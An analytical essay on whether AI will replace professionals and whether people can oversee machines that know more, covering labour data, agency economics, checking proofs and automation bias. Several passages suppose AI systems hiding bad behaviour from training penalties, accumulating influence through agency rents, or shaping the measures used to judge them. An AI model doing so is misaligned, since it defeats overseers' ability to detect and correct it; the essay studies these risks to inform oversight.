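The first premise, that machines come to outperform people in most professions, is therefore true of many tasks but not yet of whole jobs. The list of tasks is growing over months rather than decades. People who doubt the argument have a stronger case if they question whether better machines will replace anyone.

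### Why a firm might replace people

Substitution means machines do work in place of people, rather than making people's work more productive. A firm can profit from machines long before it can substitute them for anyone. Suppose a task takes *h* dollars' worth of a professional's time. A machine's attempt costs *m*, checking it costs *r*, and the attempt is acceptable with probability *p*. If it is not, the professional does the task as usual. Trying the machine first then costs *m* + *r* + (1−*p*)*h* on average, which is less than *h* whenever *ph* exceeds *m* + *r*.

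*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 through a set of demanding evaluations, the average task cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes. Suppose *m* is $27, and a professional costs $60 an hour and needs half an hour to check the result. The machine is then worth trying on a task that would take the professional four hours if it succeeds at least 24% of the time. For a one-hour task, it would have to succeed 95% of the time. Machines may therefore be widely used for long tasks while professionals still check every attempt and redo the failures.

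The pressure to remove that person comes later, when the machine is good. If it succeeds 95% of the time on the four-hour task, the firm pays $27 for the machine, $30 for the check, which is now the largest cost, and an average of $12 for redoing failures. A rival that stopped checking would pay only the $27, and would come out ahead as long as an undetected mistake cost it less than $840. That figure covers only the firm's own losses. If most of the harm fell on customers or on a town that lost its depot, a firm could save money by skipping the check even though everyone together would be worse off. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe could reduce human oversight in this way without any firm wanting that outcome.

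Machines are getting cheaper and faster. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than its predecessor and produces text up to 30% faster, and that customers can pay twice the price to make it 2.5 times faster still. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The strongest models are still too slow for some work, though. In the tests that O'Shei describes, Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answer. That delay might be acceptable to a lawyer who leaves it to read documents overnight, but not to someone on the phone to a customer.

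Because a model can be copied, it can replace people at a task in many organisations at once, whereas an accountant who becomes excellent benefits one office. When a model becomes good enough at making a particular kind of chart, every organisation that makes such charts can hand over the task in the same month. Epoch has handed over part of this task. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so thousands of clients could miss the same deadline.

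Firms may also stop training people. A junior accountant's routine work helps pay for their training. If a machine does that work, training becomes mostly a cost, and a newly trained accountant can leave for a competitor, so each firm has reason to let other firms do the training. Once few experienced people are available, machines compare better with the people a firm can hire, even if the machines have not improved.

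### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers at a fixed set of firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used these records, from the payroll company ADP, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. On this evidence, machines have not yet displaced professionals in large numbers.

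Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, at 89% of its starting level instead of 110%. This gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms produced this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing those they had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to ask Claude to do the task. Where they tend to ask for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The researchers suggest that AI replaces the knowledge found in textbooks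 and written procedures more easily than the tacit knowledge people gain through practice, and recent graduates have mostly the first kind.

It is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed, responding to an earlier version of the study that put the decline at 16%. In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that the effect is smaller in national surveys. As reasons to suspect AI, they note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they leave out technology firms. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.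 But according to a Brookings review, several of the best-known studies only compare employment trends with an occupation's exposure to AI, and exposed occupations differ from others in many ways.

If AI caused even part of the gap, the second premise needs some revision. Firms would begin replacing people by not hiring new ones, and total employment could look healthy for years while this went on. Replacement would be slower than the argument's "quickly" suggests, but harder for voters and governments to notice.

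#### Call centres

*Where will call center workers go* reports that little had changed in call centres, which ought to be among the first workplaces where machines replace people. It estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with a machine, and describes dozens of companies investing billions of dollars to bring the cost down. Little had changed mainly because the technology was not good enough. A few firms had dismissed their staff and soon rehired them, and many customers strongly preferred to talk to a person.

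In the Philippines, employment in the industry instead nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Economists have explained this with the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal power cheaper. Fortune (2026) gives the more specific reason that AI makes it easier to trade services across languages, much as automatic translation on eBay once raised exports by 17.5%. Sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky suggests in the same article that AI's weaknesses may also keep call centres in business.

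American workers have done less well. Outsource Accelerator also reports that major American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home, though some of that work may have moved abroad. SIEPR shows the same split by age among American customer service representatives as in other exposed jobs, with firms employing fewer young people while the number of older workers has stayed fairly stable or grown. Even here, the much lower price of machines has not led firms to replace people quickly.

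#### Software

A machine can be excellent at one software task without greatly changing the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that AI was clearly good at self-contained coding problems, but its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and appeared modest.

Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time on each release writing code, and the other 60% deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it. If AI makes only the coding three times as fast, each release takes about 73% as long as before (0.6 + 0.4/3), so the team can make 36% more releases. If coding took no time, the team could still make only 67% more.

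A machine can therefore outperform people at one task without replacing most of them. As machines speed up one step, the steps that still need people limit how fast the whole process runs, so those people become more important for a while. Their work also becomes the most valuable part left to automate.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that machines will take decades to replace professionals. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products from it, and getting people and firms to adopt those products, and they argue that each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Their argument does not depend on AI research slowing down, so only rapid adoption would refute it, not a record score on a benchmark.

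Narayanan and Kapoor give several causes of delay, one of which is safety. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis.

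Organisations also change slowly. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and clear gains in factory productivity from electricity. Owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and learn new ways to hire, train and manage people. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a machine may have to learn it separately in each firm. Some knowledge comes only from trying things out on people, as with new drugs or economic policies, and more computing power cannot speed up those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

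Much of the evidence on jobs fits this account. Total employment in occupations exposed to AI has kept growing, Philippine call centres employed nearly twice as many people in 2025 as in 2016, and some firms that dismissed their call-centre staff soon rehired them. The account fits less well where the work is mostly text and code and mistakes are easy to correct. Within a year, Epoch went from failing completely to automate one task to automating part of it, and AI companies have already automated much of their own programming.

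The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, remove some of the causes of delay in adopting earlier technologies. An agent can use the forms, customer records and office software that a firm already has, and it can help the firm reorganise, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to use a firm's existing systems and to install and test new software. A firm might therefore replace a clerk without reorganising the office around a machine.

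This reply is convincing about software but much less so about the other causes. Unwritten knowledge is still an obstacle, and Fable 5.1 failed to pick up Epoch's style from examples. Agents also do not change who is liable for a missed case of sepsis or how long a drug trial takes. Governments can impose further delays, and workers and customers may resist. Machines will therefore probably replace professionals within a few years in offices that produce documents and code, but much later in hospitals. A ministry has features of both. Its staff mostly write documents, but the documents affect millions of people, and the law restricts who may approve them.

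Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. They foresee a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. But they leave open what comes after that world, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their forecast therefore conflicts with the five-premise argument mainly on timing. If they are right, institutions have decades to build better checks, much longer than the argument implies.

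More time helps humans keep control only if there are people able to supervise the machines, and those people would have to learn the work somewhere. The young workers whom firms are not hiring in 2026 would have become the experienced supervisors of the 2040s. Electrification took 40 years, about the length of a working life, so even if machines are adopted that slowly, a whole generation of experts would have time to retire.

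## Whether those who know less can control those who know more

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can count on controlling machines more intelligent than themselves. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he observes that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother, but the difference in intelligence there is small, and it took a lot of evolution to produce that control. He does not predict that machines will take over, and he calls anyone who is certain of either outcome crazy.

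The third premise has many counterexamples as a general claim about knowledge, since patients, voters, shareholders and ministers control experts every day. These cases may not count against Hinton's remark, which is about intelligence, because a patient may be just as intelligent as the surgeon and lack only the training.

The control in Hinton's one example is also unusual, because a baby cannot check whether its mother is feeding it properly. It cries, and she responds because she cares about it. If machines cared about people in the same way, people might control them without understanding their work. Hinton compares training an AI system to bringing up a child, who learns mostly by copying the behaviour it sees. But people would still want to know whether the training had worked before they relied on it.

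### How people control experts

A patient with a new hip cannot judge the surgeon's technique, but can tell whether the hip still hurts. If it does, another surgeon can look at the X-rays and say whether the first one made a mistake. A court can order the hospital to pay damages, and a medical board can withdraw the surgeon's licence. Surgeons also learn from colleagues what a decent surgeon does not do. And surgeons want familiar things, such as money, sleep and respect, so patients have a fair idea of what might tempt a surgeon.

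Only the first of these safeguards uses the patient's own judgement. The second surgeon, the court's expert witnesses and the medical board know roughly as much as the first surgeon and have less reason to hide the mistake. An individual can therefore have some control over an expert who knows far more, as long as somebody else who knows enough is willing to help.

Central banks are a well-developed example in government of experts supervised by people who know less. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how legislatures do this. The bank publishes its minutes, its governors testify, and politicians can replace its leaders. Legislators know less about monetary policy than the governors, but they have economists on their staff and can see whether inflation is on target. Each check also works without the others, so a bank that explains itself badly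 still has to answer questions, and its governor can still lose the job.

Some of the safeguards that people use with human experts would work on machines without much change. Patients could still tell whether a hip hurts after a machine operated on it, and a court can hold a machine's owner or maker liable. Second opinions are less certain to work, since the only reviewer able to follow the work might be another machine with the same weaknesses. Professional norms and familiar motives are the least certain, because a machine has them only if its training produced them.

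Another reply to Hinton is that people already control things more capable than any individual. In Harvard's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) finds some support for this in old experiments, in which groups usually beat individuals at puzzles, mazes and vocabulary tests. But in one experiment, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. A large organisation can do far more work than one person without being much better at each piece of it.

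Organisations also consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order. A company trying to deceive its regulator would need many employees to cooperate, and any of them could expose the deception. AI Impacts leaves open whether control over a group weakens as the group becomes more intelligent. The history of corporations and governments is therefore good evidence that people can control very capable organisations made of people, but much weaker evidence that they can control organisations made of machines.

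### Clever agents in economics

Economists have spent decades studying how to control agents who know more than the people they work for. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used this work to criticise Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which institutions gradually stop serving people. In his reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that nothing in this large literature predicts disaster from clever agents.

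Hanson's case depends on agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond its normal pay because the principal cannot see all it knows and does. Suppose a freight company hires a planner. Careful planning takes $3,000 worth of effort and has an 80% chance of getting deliveries there on time, while careless planning takes no effort and has a 50% chance. The company cannot observe the effort, so it pays a bonus *b* only when deliveries are on time. The planner will take care if 0.8*b* − 3,000 is at least 0.5*b*, which requires a bonus of at least $10,000. At that minimum, the planner earns an average of $8,000 for $3,000 worth of effort, and the extra $5,000 is an agency rent. The company could avoid paying it if it could watch the planner work or fine the planner for late deliveries.

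This calculation doesn't depend on the planner's intelligence, and Hanson makes a similar point. The things he says do make agents harder to manage include hidden information, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and they still find modest rents. Hanson expects a principal's losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work done. He suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better to choose more capable advisers.

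But intelligence can affect the other numbers. If a cleverer planner could make careless work look successful 70% of the time instead of 50%, the company would have to offer a bonus of $30,000, and the rent would rise from $5,000 to $21,000. At that price the company might prefer careless planning. Hanson is right that cleverness does not cause this by itself, but it does cause trouble when it makes bad work harder to tell from good work, as machines will do if the third premise is true.

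Christiano thinks his scenario could happen even if AI systems earned only ordinary rents, meaning what an agent gains at its principal's expense. The systems could use these rents to gain influence, and the harm would come later, once they had more influence than people. The economics of agency measures the rents but not what the agent does with them. For example, a steward who skims 5% of a king's income costs the king only that 5% a year at first, but the king could lose far more once the steward can afford an army.

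The economic models also leave out much of what worries Christiano. Hardly any of them have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and most assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out nasty surprises. Hanson considers such objections generic, since every theory rests on assumptions, and he puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case. It is fair to ask them for a better model, but the lack of disasters in the existing models is weak evidence of safety if the models' assumptions exclude disasters.

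In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Armstrong (2019) answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England was about twelve when his protector deposed him and became Richard III, and Edward probably died soon afterwards. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. China's Guangxu Emperor also came to the throne as a child, and his regent, the Empress Dowager Cixi, later put him under house arrest. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents in countries with strong institutions, where courts enforce contracts and punish theft. In his view, Hanson's conclusion depends on whether institutions or rivals could still punish powerful AI systems.

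Commenters on Armstrong's examples objected that he had chosen only the monarchs who fell. A better test would compare how often advisers deposed child monarchs and adult ones. If the rates were similar, the gap in knowledge between ruler and adviser would not seem to matter much. Nobody in the exchange had those figures. Another commenter pointed out that Hanson discussed the average agent, while a single disastrous agent among many may be enough to justify Christiano's worry. More capable agents could improve the average result and still make the worst results worse.

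Hanson and Armstrong disagree less than they seem to, because Hanson describes what happens when someone can punish a dishonest agent and Armstrong describes what happens when nobody can. Neither shows whether anyone could punish dishonest machines that staffed a ministry.

### Checking and punishment

A simple model shows how much a principal has to know to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent can gain *g* by cutting a corner. The principal checks a share *q* of the agent's decisions, each check detects a cut corner with probability *d*, and an agent who is caught loses *L*. The expected loss from cutting the corner is *qdL*, so the agent gains nothing on average by doing it if *qdL* ≥ *g*.

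The table sets the gain at 1 and the penalty at 20.

| Chance that a check detects the fault (*d*) | Average penalty if the principal checks 10% of decisions | Share the principal must check to deter the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.25% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | More than 100% |

If checkers catch 80% of the faults in the decisions they check, checking a tenth of decisions is more than enough to deter faults. If they catch only 40%, they must check 12.5% of decisions. If they catch 4%, even checking every decision would not be enough, because the average penalty would be 0.8, less than the gain of 1. A ministry could therefore respond to a moderate loss of understanding by hiring a few more checkers. But if checkers catch less than 5% of faults (*g*/*L*), hiring more of the same quality would not restore deterrence.

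The principal could raise the penalty instead. A penalty of 25 would deter the agent even when *d* is 0.04, as long as the principal checked everything. But this assumes that the principal can impose the penalty. An agent with $10,000 cannot pay a fine of $25,000, and a regent who has taken the throne does not expect to be punished. Richard III died in battle against a rival two years after taking the throne, too late to help Edward.

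In the model, the principal also never punishes an honest agent. But checkers who understand little of the work will sometimes raise false alarms. If they flag good decisions as often as bad ones, an agent is as likely to be punished for behaving well as for cheating, so no penalty will deter it from cheating.

It is unclear what would count as a penalty for a machine. A government can fine the vendor or cancel the contract, and either would give the vendor a reason to build a better product. Developers can also penalise bad behaviour during training, and make the penalty as large as they like. But they can penalise only the bad behaviour they detect, so this training may teach a machine to hide it instead of avoiding it.

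Copies of a machine can repeat the same mistake, which gives checkers more chances to catch it. If the mistake occurs in 100 pension cases and each check has an independent 4% chance of detecting it, the chance of catching it at least once is about 98%. The ministry could then correct every copy. A low detection rate may therefore be good enough for recurring faults, but not if the checkers miss the fault for the same reason every time.

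### When checking is easier than doing

People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Computer scientists do not know how widely this holds. The P versus NP question is whether finding solutions to certain problems is significantly harder than checking them (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*).

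AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment that found something similar in people. Groups of four worked on reasoning problems, and nobody solved the last two. Even on those, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had spotted the mistake. People could recognise some wrong answers without knowing the right one. But they were checking people of similar ability, and rejecting bad suggestions did not lead them to a solution.

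#### The lattice results

In November 2026 cryptographers had to check new results that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude had produced about lattice cryptography, a leading way of protecting data against future quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that there were four papers, one describing a new attack and three supporting the security of lattice systems. The papers came with proofs that a computer can check line by line.

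People needed less than three weeks to evaluate a discovery in lattice cryptography that no person had made. Anthropic shared the results with several members of an expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on 30 November, the same day as the papers, found that against the current American standards the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

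The computer could confirm that the theorems were true, but not whether they put anyone's data at risk. The new attack gains its advantage as one part of a lattice system grows. The American standards keep that part at a fixed size and become more secure by adding more parts, so they can be safe even if the theorem is true. Cryptographers had to work this out, and while they did, Martin reports, false rumours spread on social media that RSA, a different and widely used system, had been broken.

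Human experts were responsible for the panel's verdict, but AI models did part of the checking. CIRG says in a footnote that it used them to improve the attack and estimate its cost.

This checking was possible because Anthropic disclosed the results. In the same week, American officials said that AI companies had told them of other discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not publish the discoveries. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) tried to work out from the wording of the government's advice which systems were at risk. He concluded that a common type, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He is a skilled cryptographer and may be right, but he had to guess because he could not check the discoveries themselves.

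#### What a checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians have learned much in 2026 about what people still need to check after a machine verifies a proof. They mostly use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm each step. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it does.

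Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean and forgets to exclude zero gets a false statement, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the code looks almost identical to the correct version. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of the papers it released in October, and for around 38 of them the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

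The amount people have to read to check a machine's proof varies enormously. Anthropic's machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Xena's author had to borrow a computer with 96 processor cores to run it, but a mathematician can read the few lines that state the theorem in a minute. The classification of finite simple groups, another huge theorem that a machine has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked.

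Some mathematicians now delegate this reading to AI too. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of the proof with the original papers and a second challenge the first's report. The audit found differences in how the proof stated its intermediate results, but no mathematical error.

#### A pension reform

Lean can check a mathematical proof, so people need to read only the statement being proved. For a pension reform, a computer could confirm that the formulas in a draft regulation are consistent and that no current pensioner would receive less than before. It could not confirm that the reform is fair to both workers and pensioners, because somebody would first have to define fairness precisely enough for a computer to test, and most of the disagreement about a pension reform is over what such requirements should be.

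The results also come too late to be much help. Someone who is 25 in 2026 will turn 67 in 2068, and by then wages, birth rates and several governments will have affected their pension as well. The ministry won't be able to observe what would have happened under the old rules. It can still catch some faults sooner, such as by trying the reform in one region or watching for late payments. But a machine's reform could pass these checks and still slowly disadvantage people with interrupted careers.

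### Whether checking will stay expensive

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* turns the difference between Lean proofs and pension reforms into a model. For each task, it compares what a machine's work costs with what it costs people to check it:

- cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))
- cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, and *A* and *P* are public knowledge and the firm's private knowledge. In the second formula, *w* is the wage of an expert checker, *S* is the expert's experience, and *t* is the time until the true result becomes known. This time may be milliseconds for an error in a computer program and years for an investment in a new company. The waiting counts as a cost even if nobody is checking, because someone remains responsible for a mistake that has not yet come to light. More experience reduces the cost, but experts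 may charge for it. A checker with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more per task.

A task is cheap to automate if a machine can do it for less than a person, and affordable to verify if checking the work costs less than the most anyone would pay for the check. These two tests sort tasks into four zones, shown here with invented numbers for an economy of 100 tasks.

| | People can afford to check the work | People cannot afford to check it |
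|---|---|---|
| Machines do it more cheaply | Safe industrial zone: 50 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 20 tasks |
| People do it more cheaply | Human artisan zone: 20 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 10 tasks |

In the runaway risk zone, firms save money by using machines whose work nobody checks. The model's main measure of danger is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This measure can be misleading. In the table, both shares are 70%, so the gap is zero, yet machines do 20 tasks without adequate checks. A government could better measure the unchecked work in its economy by counting the tasks in the runaway risk zone.

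*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the gap will widen. This follows largely from its formulas, in which computing power lowers the cost of doing the work but not the cost of checking it. The paper allows that better tools could make checking less costly, for instance by helping experts see where a system is going wrong before it finishes. But it treats human time and experience as the limit, and expects the supply of experienced checkers to shrink as machines take over the work that trains them.

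Mathematics is a clear counterexample so far. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that mathematicians can now use AI to formally verify their own papers, with a subscription to a leading model and a list of instructions. Liehr and colleagues describe having to design special methods for this early in 2026. By November, a basic set of instructions was enough for most self-contained papers of under 150 pages. Within the same year, AI made proofs easier both to produce and to check.

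*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns against relying on AI to check AI, because similar systems may have the same blind spots, which creates false confidence. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, both will miss only 4% of them. If they miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. This warning applies to Asher's two agents and to the models that helped estimate the cost of the lattice attack. It applies much less to Lean, which checks every proof against fixed logical rules and does not depend on a language model's judgement. Lean has had at least one bug, but there is no particular reason to expect the AI system that writes a proof to make the same error.

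Checking therefore does not stay difficult for work that a fixed test can settle, which includes proofs and some software. It is much more likely to stay difficult for pension reform and many business decisions, because faster computers cannot shorten the wait for results, which for pension reform lasts until 2068. As machines improve, the amount of work that people can easily check may grow quickly in some professions and hardly at all in the ones that governments depend on most.

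### Reasoning that nobody can follow

Rost considers the extreme case, a machine that has limited powers in government but is far more capable than any person or institution. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, and asks whether the arrangement could meet six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut the machine down, freedom from arbitrary power, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails.

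Rost finds structural problems with four of them. Better institutions might solve two, by enforcing limits on the machine's scope and by avoiding dependence on a single system. He thinks the other two, legitimacy and freedom from arbitrary power, need new political theory. Citizens cannot accept or reject a justification they cannot understand, and a right to contest the machine's decisions means little if no person can match its abilities.

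Whether people can control a machine they don't understand depends largely on why they don't understand it. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see the machine's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not follow it. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit new crimes, is an example of opacity. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it although its maker kept the method secret. The method was a simple statistical one that people could have followed if the company had disclosed it. Research on the internal workings of AI systems may reduce opacity much as disclosure would have, but it would not help with reasoning that is beyond human minds.

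Rost's most useful point is that the usual safeguards could fail together. A legislature can question a central bank, judge its results and dismiss its governor, and each can make up for weakness in another. But all three require someone who can tell whether the bank is doing well. If nobody can, the legislature does not know what to ask, which results to trust or when to dismiss the governor. The machine might also be able to influence the official measures of success, because it might understand them better than its supervisors do.

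Rost anticipates the objection that it is unfair to judge a superhuman machine by standards designed for humans. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and the European Union less well on freedom from arbitrary power. This is a reasonable defence of the standards, but there is a further problem with how he defines a "radical" gap in ability. He calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer judge the machine well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so the safeguards fail almost by definition. The paper cannot show that machines will ever create such a gap in a pensions ministry.

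The analysis also covers only one machine. Rost accepts that several machines with different goals might check one another, which would restore something like the check a second surgeon gives a patient. He also suggests confining such machines to areas where people can judge them by their results. That would probably exclude pension reform, because its results take decades to appear.

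## How well people check machine work in practice

The third premise is that people who know less cannot reliably check those who know more. Researchers can test it by giving people machine work that contains mistakes and counting how many they catch. Most participants in the experiments below are doctors who could have done the work themselves, whereas a pensions minister could not write the regulations that machines draft. If doctors often miss a machine's mistakes, a minister will probably miss more, but if doctors catch most of them, that is little evidence that a minister would.

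### Approving, sampling and stopping

Suppose a ministry's machines also decide individual pension claims. Officials could approve each decision before any money moves, check a sample of decisions afterwards, or keep only the power to stop the machines if something seems wrong. Approval can prevent a particular mistake, but it takes time in every case. Sampling takes much less work and shows how often the machines go wrong, but it comes too late for some of the pensioners affected. Keeping the power to stop the machines takes little work until someone uses it, but that power is useless if nobody notices a problem or if the ministry has no other way to pay pensions that week.

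*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that oversight should be stricter when the results of a task are hard to verify or undo. It contrasts drafting an email, which is easy to reverse, with sending one. A ministry could apply this by letting machines calculate pensions freely but requiring an official's approval before they stop anyone's payments.

That approval might still be a formality. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the machine in practice. An official who has two minutes per case and no access to the claimant's records meets none of these conditions, but may still take the blame when a claimant wrongly loses a payment.

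### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. People may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or they may fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Most experiments measure the first kind because researchers can easily plant wrong advice. An accountant who relied on the machine in Surge AI's test, where the client heard nothing about her tax deadline, would have made the second kind of error.

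*Augmentation or erosion* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest test of how well people check machine work. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Real products may be wrong much less often, so these figures do not show how many mistakes radiologists miss at work.

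#### Measuring it

The measured rate of automation bias depends on which cases researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all the assessments in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert. This error could not occur in those assessments, so its rate in the rest was higher than 7%. The experts changed their answer only 67 times in total, and more than half of those changes were for the worse.

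Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a better measure in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, showed them an AI system's answers with sources, and let them change their own answers. They calculated how often physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice and how often physicians who were initially right resisted incorrect advice, both of which would be 100% for a perfect checker.

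The physicians scored about 64% and 65%. In 17 of their 736 decisions (2%), they gave up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one. Those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and the machine was wrong. The system still raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%, because it was right much more often than it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see the improvement but miss that its physicians accepted about a third of the machine's errors in cases they had first answered correctly.

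Sources made the physicians more trusting of both right and wrong answers. When they thought none of the sources supported a wrong answer, they resisted it in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought a source did support it, they resisted in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and plausible mistakes may be both easier to support and harder to reject. But as machines get better at justifying their answers, their remaining mistakes may become harder to catch. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a related pattern that the third premise would predict: people defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to verify.

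#### Training and warnings

People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

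The damage per error was probably larger than the overall gap suggests. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap came entirely from the other three cases and averaged 28 points there. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But every physician was offered AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

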